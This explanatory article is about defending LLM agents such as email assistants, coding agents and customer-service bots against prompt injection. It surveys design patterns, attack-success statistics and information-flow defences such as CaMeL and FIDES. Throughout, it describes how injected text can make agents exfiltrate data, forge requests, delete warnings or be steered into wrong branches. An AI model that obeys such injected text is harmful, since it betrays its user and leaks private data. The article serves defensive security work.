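# Securing deployed LLM agents against prompt injection: case studies of email assistants, coding agents and customer-service bots

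## How untrusted text can take over an agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and writes text. An attacker writes text that ends up in the model's input and makes the model act against the intentions of its user or developer. The name dates from 2022. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he took it from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the website's database.

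A successful prompt injection can do much more damage in an LLM agent than in a model that only writes replies, where it can only spoil a reply. In an agent, the model also carries out requests by choosing and calling tools, which are functions such as reading a file, sending an email or posting a comment. Email assistants, coding agents and customer-service bots are all agents, and much of what they read comes from strangers. Nobody has yet found a way to make the model itself immune, so designers try to change the software around it so that a hijacked model can do little harm. These changes can make the agent less useful, cost money or require more human attention.

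### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop. The model's input begins with the system prompt, where the developer describes the agent's role and lists its tools, followed by the user's request. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, such as a search of the inbox for messages about a project. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the end of the input, and the model runs again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces an answer. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) identifies the usual form of the loop as ReAct, which alternates reasoning, action and observation.

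An agent becomes vulnerable when its software adds an email or web page to the model's input. This text is untrusted, meaning an attacker could have written it, and it sits in the same sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model works on) as the developer's instructions. Markers show where each part begins, but nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts separate. The same layers process all of it, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out, so a sentence in an email can steer the model just as a sentence from the user can.

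In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the two attacks. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a comparable fix. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged outsider can manipulate into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

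An injection does not have to look like an instruction. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes attacks on control flow, which change the actions an agent takes or their order, from attacks on the data passed to those actions. An agent paying an invoice may take exactly the steps its user intended and still send the money to an account number that the attacker supplied. An injection can also be a false claim. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The request is legitimate only if the approval is real, and the agent cannot determine that from the email's text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who wrote the paper, built 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause, with one version of each pair asserting an authority that the user had never granted. Two versions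 of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Who attacks, and what they want

A prompt injection attack can come from the user, who types malicious text straight into the agent, or from a third party, who plants it where the agent will read it while working for an honest user. Security writers call the first kind direct and the second indirect. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one name for both, but its case studies show why a designer has to know which attacker to expect.

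The email assistant has the same access as its user, so the user gains nothing by attacking it. The danger comes from anyone who can send that user an email or a calendar invitation. For a furniture shop's customer-service bot, the main risk is what customers type, such as an attempt to return somebody else's order. The bot looks things up in the company's own documents, which outsiders cannot easily write to. However, a third party may trick an innocent customer into pasting a malicious prompt. A booking assistant is exposed to both its users and outside text. Users may try to find out a colleague's schedule, and hotel descriptions may contain instructions to book the expensive suite.

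Attackers' most discussed goal is exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone not entitled to it, inside an email, a link or a public comment. Unwanted actions can be as serious. A hijacked email assistant could write to a coworker in the user's name and ask for approval of something security-sensitive, or delete a warning before the user sees it. Some attackers only want to change the system's answer. In David C's example, a job applicant hides text in a CV to get it through an automated screening. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also list exhausting the system's resources as a goal, so that it stops working for everyone.

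### The three conditions for data theft

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and has some way to send the data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Anyone who can get text in front of an agent with all three could steal its data.

Data can leave an agent through more channels than people tend to expect, including a tool that can make any web request, an image that loads from an address the attacker chooses, or a link that the user clicks. An ordinary email account meets all the conditions for data theft, because the inbox is private, strangers write to it, and the agent can send messages. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft since April 2023, including Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak). Vendors fixed most of them quickly, usually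 by blocking the channel and leaving the model as vulnerable to injected instructions as before. They cannot do this for users who assemble their own agents from separately made tools, because the dangerous combination may exist only on the user's machine.

Removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft but not the other attacks. An assistant with no channel to the outside can still delete its user's mail or summarize it falsely.

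### Defences in the model, the user and the system

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues sort defences by where they act. At the model level, developers write warnings into the prompt or train the model to ignore instructions that arrive in data. At the user level, the agent asks a person to confirm sensitive actions. At the system level, software outside the model checks or restricts what the model can do.

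Training makes a bad response less likely, but the model can still give one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current attempts to separate instructions from data as best-effort heuristics that nobody can prove will hold. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that instruction hierarchies, a training method that teaches models to give trusted instructions more weight, reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

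Training a model on more attacks does not reliably make it safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two automated attack tools against the same small model, retrained one copy of it on each tool's successful attacks, and then tested both copies on attacks that neither had been trained on. At worst, these attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on 7,132 attacks, and in only 11 against the copy trained on 4,282. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had picked tasks on which the original model was already weak, but the copy trained on more attacks did worse in three of their four set-ups. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition, since a tool that finds a working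 trick keeps rewording it.

In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, training a model specifically to resist prompt injection seems to have backfired. The user asked only for a summary of some emails, so the agent should not have replied to any. When the emails falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to answer, an agent built on the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B replied 54.0% of the time. With a version of the model that had the training, the agent replied 88.2% of the time. The researchers suggest that the training had targeted the look of familiar attacks, while these emails looked like normal business.

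User confirmation would in theory catch nearly every attack, but people get tired and approve things, and an email can contain stolen data that its reader does not notice.

System-level defences include filters and isolation. Filters scan text for signs of an attack. They are usually models themselves, so an attacker has to get past two models, which is harder but far from impossible. Filters can also stop an agent from doing legitimate work. In the experiment that Help Net Security describes, an agent behind the PromptGuard filter finished only 16.19% of its users' real tasks under one attack, because the filter threw out whole documents the agent needed. In a simple version of isolation, the agent commits to a short list of tools before it reads anything untrusted, and ordinary code disables the rest. The disabled tools stay unavailable even if an attacker hijacks the model, because the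 protection does not depend on the model.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that a system which isolates the agent's actions from all outside text will also ignore a genuine approval from the head of department. They argue informally that no fixed policy can block every attack that relies on a false claim, such as a forged approval, without also blocking some legitimate requests. That seems right as long as the agent can't independently check the claim, and it means that a designer has to decide which useful behaviour to give up.

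### How small failure rates add up

A model that resists 99 out of 100 injections will probably fail at least once in 100 independent attempts, and each attempt may require the attacker only to send an email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is about 63%. To keep the total risk over 100 attempts down to 1%, the success rate for each attempt would have to be about one in ten thousand.

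Real attempts are not independent, and tests of Anthropic's Claude models give some idea of how far results differ from the formula. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for two later models from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The fourth column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate. Only the two bottom rows come from the same benchmark.

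| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Same number, if independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% (100 attempts) | 99% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | almost 100% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% (15 attempts) | 7.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% (15 attempts) | 3.0% | Schneier on Security |

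Opus 4.5 also comes to 63%, but this is a coincidence. The measured figures are all below the formula's values, probably because attacks succeed right away in some test scenarios and almost never in others, so more attempts at the hard ones add little. The measured figures still rise well above the single-attempt rate.

The newest models resist prompt injection much better, which is the best evidence against pessimism about training. In the July 2026 comparison that Schneier on Security quotes, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, ten times the rate for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 shows that model matching or beating Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. However, Anthropic's card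 for Opus 5 also gives an attack success rate of 3.70% without safeguards, which suggests that some of the protection comes from outside the model.

A low score also applies only to the attacks tested. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's work, fewer than 1% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against an email assistant, but an automated attacker that manipulated the apparent context of each request, such as who had sent it and on what authority, succeeded 96.7% of the time. The agent's environment can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6, which did badly in the graphical interface, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, according to VentureBeat.

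### The guiding principle and four questions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that the model will sometimes fail. They therefore require that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input cannot trigger a consequential action, meaning a tool call that changes something, discloses something or spends money. They apply the same principle to the agent's replies, because a reply containing a link can leak data just as an email can. They offer six design patterns that meet the principle to different degrees.

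In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on the paper of the same name, Willison (2025) advises assuming that an attacker who gets any text into the model's input controls everything the model produces afterwards, including tool calls. David C relays a version that is easy to apply: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, a stranger should not be able to send mail from the user's account, so a model that has just read a stranger's email should not be able to either.

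To apply the principle to a particular agent, a designer needs the answers to four questions.

1. Who can write each input? The furniture shop's bot reads internal documents, but if someone adds product reviews to them, every customer becomes an author. Tool descriptions count as well, since *SPA* notes that they usually enter the model's input before any tool has run.
2. Which tools are consequential? Reading a calendar is not, while sending, deleting and refunding are. Email to colleagues belongs on the list even though it never leaves the company, because a forged request to a coworker can do harm without any data getting out.
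3. Which data is secret, and from whom? A customer may see her own orders, and the next customer may not.
4. Which channels lead out? Sending email is the obvious one. Links, images that load by themselves, public comments and the text of a reply that the user did ask for can all carry data to an attacker.

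## Six ways to keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Once a designer knows which inputs strangers can write and which tools are consequential, the next step is to stop those inputs from triggering those tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for doing this. They accept that all six make the agent less flexible, because they doubt that an agent able to attempt any task can be made reliably safe with current language models.

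### Action-selector

In the action-selector pattern, the model reads the user's request and picks an action from a list the developer wrote in advance. Ordinary code carries out the action and shows the result to the user, but never returns it to the model.

This model never reads emails or web pages, so an attacker cannot use them to hijack it. But anyone who writes a request, or persuades an innocent user to paste one, can trigger any action on the list, so every action has to be safe for any of these people to trigger.

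The action-selector pattern suits requests such as "open my calendar". It rules out any task in which the model has to read something before it can continue, such as summarizing an inbox. One of the paper's case studies is an assistant that finds and moves files on a user's computer. With this pattern, the developer would have to build most of the search into the predefined commands, and the assistant would lose most of its ability to find a file from a vague description.

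### Plan-then-execute

A plan-then-execute agent writes down its tool calls after reading only the user's request. Software then enforces that plan. The model may read the results of each call, for example to compose the text of an email, but it cannot add, drop or reorder calls.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The agent plans two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to send an email to john.doe@company.com. Suppose a stranger has sent the user a meeting invitation with a prompt injection in its description. The model reads the injection while it composes the email, but the plan contains only one email and one recipient, so the injection cannot make the agent write to the stranger or delete anything. It can still alter the body of the email, for example by leaving out a meeting or by adding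 a request, in the user's name, that John Doe approve something.

A plan protects only the details it specifies. John Doe's address is safe because the plan includes it. If the plan had left the recipient to be filled in later, the injection could have supplied it. Similarly, a plan for the file assistant might limit the agent to one search command and one move command without specifying the files. An injection could then use those commands to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

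Software also has to enforce the plan, because a plan that the model can ignore is a weak defence. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports a test of four models that wrote a plan first but used it only as guidance. Attacks succeeded 79.05% of the time on average, compared with 90.55% for the same models in an ordinary agent loop.

Even an enforced plan can disclose private data, and sometimes it should, as when a reply to a meeting request tells the sender when the user is free. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally distinguishes this from theft by counting an injection as a breach when it lets the attacker learn something about the user's data that the task would not otherwise have revealed. Under this definition, a reply containing a secret that the plan never releases is a breach, while the meeting reply is not.

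### Map-reduce

In map-reduce, software gives each untrusted document to a separate model that has no tools and no access to the other documents. Each model has to answer in a narrow format, such as a number or a yes or no, and ordinary code combines the answers.

For example, suppose four people apply for a job, an isolated model scores each résumé from 0 to 10, and code ranks the candidates by score. Diaz, the weakest candidate, hides an instruction in his résumé to give him full marks and reject everyone else. The scores below are invented.

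| Candidate | Score without the injection | Score with it | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 8 | 8 | 1st to 2nd |
| Baker | 7 | 7 | 2nd to 3rd |
| Chen | 6 | 6 | 3rd to 4th |
| Diaz | 4 | 10 | 4th to 1st |

Only the model that scores Diaz reads Diaz's text. If one model had read all four résumés, the text could have lowered the other scores too. The code rejects anything except a whole number from 0 to 10, so the scoring model cannot pass on a sentence or an out-of-range score.

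Diaz can still do harm. If the company interviews the top two, Baker loses her interview even though her score never changed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a candidate could also climb the ranking by sending a particularly good-looking résumé, though that takes more effort than adding a line of hidden text. An employer using this design would still want a person to read the résumés at the top.

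The paper's other example is an agent that finds this month's invoices and sends them to the accounting department. A separate model classifies each file as an invoice or not. A malicious file can cause itself to be sent to accounting, but not any other file.

The pattern rules out tasks that depend on reading several documents together. A model given only one document cannot detect that two applicants copied the same cover letter, or follow an argument through a chain of emails stored as separate files. The agent also has to run a model once for every document.

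### Dual LLM

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software running between the two models, stores each piece of untrusted text under a variable name and shows the privileged model only that name.

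With the John Doe request, the agent would work as follows.

1. The privileged model asks for today's calendar. The controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to turn $VAR1 into an email. The controller inserts the real calendar text, runs the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks for $VAR2 to be sent to John Doe. The controller puts the real text into the email and sends it.

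The privileged model has seen only the user's request and two variable names. The hostile invitation can take over the quarantined model and change the email's body, as it could under plan-then-execute, but it cannot change the recipient.

For this request, the two patterns give the same protection. The dual LLM is more flexible for other requests, because the privileged model can choose its next step as it goes without being exposed to an attack. However, it sees only variable names, so it has almost no information about the previous step's result. Willison allows one exception to the ban on passing text back. If the quarantined model must choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that it returned one of them and pass that on. An assistant could sort email into "urgent" and "not urgent" this way, although the sender of a malicious email could still choose its category.

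Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use a similar trick to explain the résumé screener's ranking. The privileged model writes a sentence with gaps, such as "[candidate] has [number] more years of experience than the others." Quarantined models extract the years from each résumé, and a program does the subtraction and fills in the gaps. An applicant who lies can put a false number in the explanation but cannot change its wording.

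Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes all the protection. The user may also see the quarantined model's answer and can be fooled by it. Willison imagined a summary that persuades the user to paste a block of scrambled private data into an attacker's website. This attack works without either model calling a tool.

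### Code-then-execute

In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a complete program before the agent reads any untrusted data. For the John Doe request, the program might look like this:

```
schedule = calendar.read(today)
body = quarantined_model("Write this up as an email", schedule)
email.write(body, to="john.doe@company.com")
```

Again, the recipient is safe but an attacker can tamper with the body. A program has two advantages over a short list of calls. It can contain loops and conditions, so it can handle requests where the number of emails isn't known in advance, such as emailing everyone the user meets regularly. It also specifies where each piece of data comes from and goes, so other software can check those movements, as Willison explains in describing CaMeL, Google DeepMind's implementation of the pattern.

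An attacker can still influence values in the program, and so affect which branch runs. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) likens this to corrupting the data that someone's code uses, as opposed to running your own code on their computer. If a user asks for the best headphones under $200, a hostile product review might change which pair a quarantined model prefers. But it cannot make the program open the user's bank account, and if the program checks the price in ordinary code, it cannot get a $2,000 pair into the basket either. A designer should therefore put as many of the user's conditions as possible into code and leave the quarantined model only the judgements that need a model.

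The paper's SQL agent illustrates a drawback of this pattern. The agent answers questions about a company's databases, such as how salaries are distributed in a department. It writes queries in SQL, the standard database language, then writes Python code to analyze the results and draw charts. An unprotected version reads the results, decides whether they answer the question, and tries again if they don't. That feedback is useful, but it lets anyone who can write to the database attack the model.

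In the protected version, the results go straight from the database to the generated Python code and no model reads them, so injections in the database cannot influence a model. The agent can still write a query, analyze the results and draw a chart, but it can no longer check the answer. Suppose the database stores departments as numbers and the model searches for a name. The query returns nothing, and the user gets an empty chart. An agent that could read the result would probably have noticed the problem and looked up the number.

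The person asking the question can also attack the SQL agent, because the model has to read the question to write code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore run the Python code in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what it can reach. The sandbox doesn't make the agent less useful, but private data can still leave in the charts and analysis that the agent is supposed to produce. Database permissions should therefore block salary queries from anyone who shouldn't see salaries.

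Asking the user to judge each answer would restore some of the lost feedback. The paper describes checking every step this way as impractical, because interruptions increase with the number of questions, attempts and database queries.

### Context-minimization

Context-minimization removes text from the model's input once it is no longer needed. It mainly protects against prompt injection by the user. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to talk the model into a large discount. The model first turns the message into a database query for current offers. Software then deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from the query results alone, without seeing the request for a discount.

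Willison found this pattern slightly confusing, and it is easy to miss that the customer's message still shapes the query, so anything the query carries forward can contain an injection. In the paper's medical case study, a chatbot summarizes a patient's symptoms, gets a diagnosis from a database or a doctor, and explains it to the patient. Deleting the patient's message before the explanation helps, but the model's summary of the symptoms may still contain text that the patient planted. A stricter version also deletes the summary, so the explanation depends only on the diagnosis. Another option is to replace the free-text summary with a form that has no room for sentences.

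The pattern does not protect against injections in the retrieved data, which the model still reads. It also makes conversation worse. The medical chatbot's explanation cannot address anything the patient wrote that the summary left out, such as a worry about a particular drug. The pattern would be a poor choice for tutoring or negotiation, where a good reply depends on the other person's exact words.

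### The ten case studies

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications, usually starting with an unsafe design and improving it. They recommend combining patterns because no single one is likely to deal with every attacker. The table lists the patterns used in their more secure designs and a weakness that remains.

| Application | Patterns used | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
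| File and command assistant | Dual LLM, map-reduce | A malicious file can get itself moved or copied to the wrong place |
| SQL agent | Plan-then-execute in its code form, with a sandbox | Charts and analysis can leak private data |
| Email and calendar assistant | Plan-then-execute or code-then-execute; dual LLM | Injected text can alter an email or hide data in it |
| Customer-service bot | Action-selector, context-minimization | A manipulated message can match the wrong approved request |
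| Booking assistant | Dual LLM or code-then-execute | A hotel's description can distort the hotel's own rating |
| Product recommender | Map-reduce | A fake review can praise its product in every category |
| Résumé screener | Map-reduce, dual LLM | A résumé can raise its own score or invent experience |
| Medication leaflet bot | Context-minimization | A user can get the bot to leave out relevant warnings |
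| Medical diagnosis chatbot | Context-minimization, fixed formats | A patient's text can distort the list of symptoms |
| Software engineering agent | Dual LLM with a fixed format | An instruction might fit inside a function name |

Two of these weaknesses come from outside the paper. The booking assistant's weakness follows from its design, in which a quarantined model rates a hotel after reading the hotel's own text. For the software engineering agent, Willison questioned the paper's suggested 30-character limit on function names.

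The case studies analyze designs and contain no measurements, so when Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that a design reduces usefulness only slightly, they are giving an expert opinion. They are most confident about narrow applications like the résumé screener, where the steps are the same every time.

### Can a useful agent keep to a fixed plan?

The main objection to these patterns is that a useful agent has to change its plan after it reads something. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, an agent has to plot last week's sales from a billing service. Its plan uses a web address that the service has since replaced, so the request fails. A person would look up the new address, but an agent with a fixed plan may repeat the failed request and never finish. In the second, a coding agent has to run tests and fix whatever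 fails. It can't know which file to edit until it reads the error log, and each repair may change the next error.

This objection doesn't apply to tasks where the outside data only fills in values. The steps for sending a schedule or scoring a résumé don't depend on what the calendar or résumé contains. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant will very rarely need untrusted data to determine its actions. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a popular set of simulated tasks for testing agents, require a change of plan or permissions. Xiang and colleagues cite this figure as a flaw in the test, because a defence with a fixed plan can score well without being tested on the difficult tasks. They are right that a good AgentDojo score is little evidence that a defence works for debugging. The figure also doesn't show how often real users need their agents to replan.

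When a developer can predict what the agent might find, the plan can include a branch for each possibility. Piet and colleagues examined WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites. They concluded that a program written in advance could handle every task, and that 81% of the tasks needed no model while the program ran. They did not build and test an agent, and their analysis assumes that each website offers a complete, documented set of functions that programs can call, which most websites do not. Their result suggests that the lack of these functions prevents web agents from using fixed programs more than any need to replan does.

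Planning every action in advance is harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, built a dual LLM agent that writes its entire plan before it sees the screen. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models working without it.

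Branches also create a weakness, because an attacker who cannot add a step may still be able to trick the quarantined model into choosing the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their demonstrations, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because its plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices.

Better planning has since recovered some of the lost usefulness. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, which combines five candidate plans into one branching program before the agent sees the screen. COBRA completed 36 of 86 tasks, compared with 22 for the earlier system, but that is still fewer than half.

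Some tasks need a new plan that nobody could have prepared. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) designed *Kaer* to allow this without letting the planning model read untrusted text. Its planner assigns steps to several agents, any of which might be malicious. An agent that fails can only choose a reason from a fixed list, such as a missing file or a refused connection. The planner then repairs the plan with a small set of operations, such as retrying a step, adding one or giving it to another agent. Software rejects any repaired plan that gives an agent a capability the user has not authorized. It also rejects a plan that passes one agent's output to another unless a central registry lists the second as an allowed recipient.

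Mallick and colleagues wrote 14 tasks, each with an obstacle that shows up only partway through, and ran each task five times without an attacker. They also ran 820 trials in which the agent that reads files was malicious. The table shows their results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ControlValve is an earlier defence that sets limits on the agents' actions before work begins.

| System | Tasks completed | Attacks blocked |
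|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.4% | 35.0% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% | 69.8% |
| Kaer, with failures described in free text | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Kaer, with fixed failure codes | 64.3% | 92.3% |

The two versions of Kaer differ only in how a failed agent reports its problem. Replacing free text with fixed codes cut the number of successful attacks from 199 to 63 but also lowered the task completion rate by ten percentage points. With fixed codes, Kaer's completion rate was 27 percentage points below that of the undefended system. The gap was wider on DeepSeek V4 Pro, where Kaer completed 41.4% of tasks and the undefended system completed 84.3%.

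Kaer reliably solved 8 of the 14 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. It did well when the repair was obvious from the type of failure, such as retrying after a timeout. Most of the tasks it failed required the planner to learn a fact that an agent had discovered, such as where some missing data was stored. An agent can use a fixed code to report that the data is missing, but not where it is stored. Kaer also replans only when an agent reports a failure. In one task, the original plan left out a source of customer complaints, every agent reported success, and the user got an incomplete summary.

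Most of the attacks that still worked against Kaer avoided replanning. The malicious agent reported success and put its injection in the results, which the next agent read and obeyed. When Mallick and colleagues made the malicious agent do this every time, Kaer blocked 86.6% of attacks. Adding a model to check each result raised that to 96.8%, but that model has to read the untrusted text itself.

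The objection is strongest when the untrusted text contains the instructions the user wants followed, as when a user asks an agent to run an experiment described in a project's README file or to set up a program by following a web page. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of the dual LLM design, since the planner would have to read the text that the design hides from it. Xiang and colleagues suggest, but do not test, letting a second model review each proposed change to the plan from a structured summary, without seeing the original text, and asking a person when the user's intentions are unclear. A structured summary can show that the agent proposes to install a certain package, but the reviewer still needs another source to determine whether the package is safe.

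## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

An agent can plan its actions before it reads anything untrusted, but it often has to take some details of those actions from text that a stranger could have written. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in Willison's dual LLM pattern. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

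Information-flow control can stop this attack. Software labels each piece of data with its origin and its permitted readers, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) builds on work that Dorothy Denning published in 1976.

### The label rules

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about adding the technique to real agents, breaks it into three steps.

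1. Label each input. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label marks it as public or private, or lists the people who may read it.
2. Propagate the labels. Anything the agent produces gets a label that combines the labels of its sources.
3. Check before each tool call. A policy engine, which is ordinary software, compares the labels with the rules for that tool. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

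A result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If R(*x*) is the set of people who may read document *x*, then only people in R(*x*) ∩ R(*y*) may read a text made from *x* and *y*.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read a budget, while Ben, Carla and Dev may read a supplier's contract. A summary of both documents may go only to Ben and Carla, because only they may read both. If the supplier wrote the contract, the summary is also untrusted, even if the agent took most of it from the budget.

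Labels are harder to propagate through a language model than through ordinary code, because nobody can trace precisely which inputs affected a model's output. Costa and colleagues therefore give the output the combined label of everything in the model's input. After the model reads one untrusted email, all its later outputs, including tool calls, are labeled untrusted.

The check before a tool call usually enforces one or both of these policies:

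- The agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it.
- The agent may send data only to people who are permitted to read it.

The confidentiality policy limits what an attacker can learn by hijacking the agent, but it does not prevent the hijacking. The integrity policy lets users share their own secrets on purpose, because an injection cannot have caused a trusted request.

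For tools that send messages, Costa and colleagues allow a call if it satisfies either policy. An agent that has read a stranger's email can therefore still write to people who are allowed to see everything it read. However, an injection could also make the agent send one of those people a forged request.

### CaMeL: labels on every value in a program

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a code-then-execute agent that labels every value in its program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together.

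Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

```
message = read_latest_email()
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, body="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It gives every value a tag, which Debenedetti and colleagues call a capability, recording the value's sources and permitted readers. On the second line, it passes the email to the quarantined model, which must answer with an email address. By the third line, the interpreter holds these values:

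| Value | Source | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| message | The inbox | Untrusted |
| address | The message, through the quarantined model | Untrusted |
| body | The program, written from the user's request | Trusted |

Before sending an email, the interpreter runs the email tool's policy, a Python function that receives the tool call and the labels on its arguments and returns a decision with a reason. In Willison's version, the policy requires a trusted recipient. An injection in the email can change the recipient's address but not the address's label. If the user's policies already recognize the address, the email can go out. Otherwise, the agent can ask the user to approve it.

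This design also helps protect the user's privacy. The quarantined model's task is easier than the privileged model's, so it can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model then sees the user's request but never the user's emails.

The main burden is writing and maintaining the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he struggles with this kind of configuration. The policies also don't transfer easily between applications. *AutoDojo* (2026) leaves CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn, a set of GitHub, shopping and everyday tasks, because each part would need extensive policies of its own. When Li and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDyn, it completed none of the tasks with any model they tried.

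CaMeL also checks each policy only when the program reaches the relevant call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates security alerts and must get approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. If its program has no approval step, CaMeL catches the problem only at the end, after the whole investigation has run. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program before any tool runs and reports what needs repair to the privileged model. It can also enforce rules about an entire run, such as requiring the agent to eventually close or escalate every incident ticket. To keep the check manageable, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop might run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

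The protection depends on the interpreter tracking labels correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter failed to carry a label forward, and no formal proof rules out others. They wrote an interpreter for a new programming language, with a computer-checked proof that its labels propagate correctly.

### FIDES: a label on the agent's context

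Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to work within the ordinary agent loop, where a model chooses each step after seeing the last result. FIDES keeps a label for the planning model's context (all the text in its input). The context starts as trusted because it contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request. If an untrusted email entered it, the policies would block most consequential actions for the rest of the run.

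FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, much as a dual LLM agent does. But it hides only data that would change the context's label, so the planning model can still read the trusted parts of a result. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the model might see the amounts and dates but only variable names in place of the descriptions.

The planning model can use a hidden value in three ways. It can pass the variable to a tool unread, ask a quarantined model a question about it, or reveal its contents and accept the effect on the context's label. In one test task, a user asks about the reviews of a Paris hotel and wants a room there if its rating is above 4. The agent works as follows:

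1. It fetches the reviews, and FIDES stores them in a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model for a summary and, separately, whether the rating is above 4. Each answer goes into a new variable.
3. It reveals the answer about the rating, which is "true".
4. It books the room and replies to the user with the summary, which it has never read.

A strict policy would block the booking, because the word "true" came from untrusted text and revealing it made the context untrusted. Costa and colleagues suggest adding an answer's type to its label. A policy could then accept a yes or no, which carries only one bit of information and has no room for an injected instruction, while refusing free text, which could contain one. A dishonest review could still change the answer. Costa and colleagues did not use this feature in their tests because few tasks needed it.

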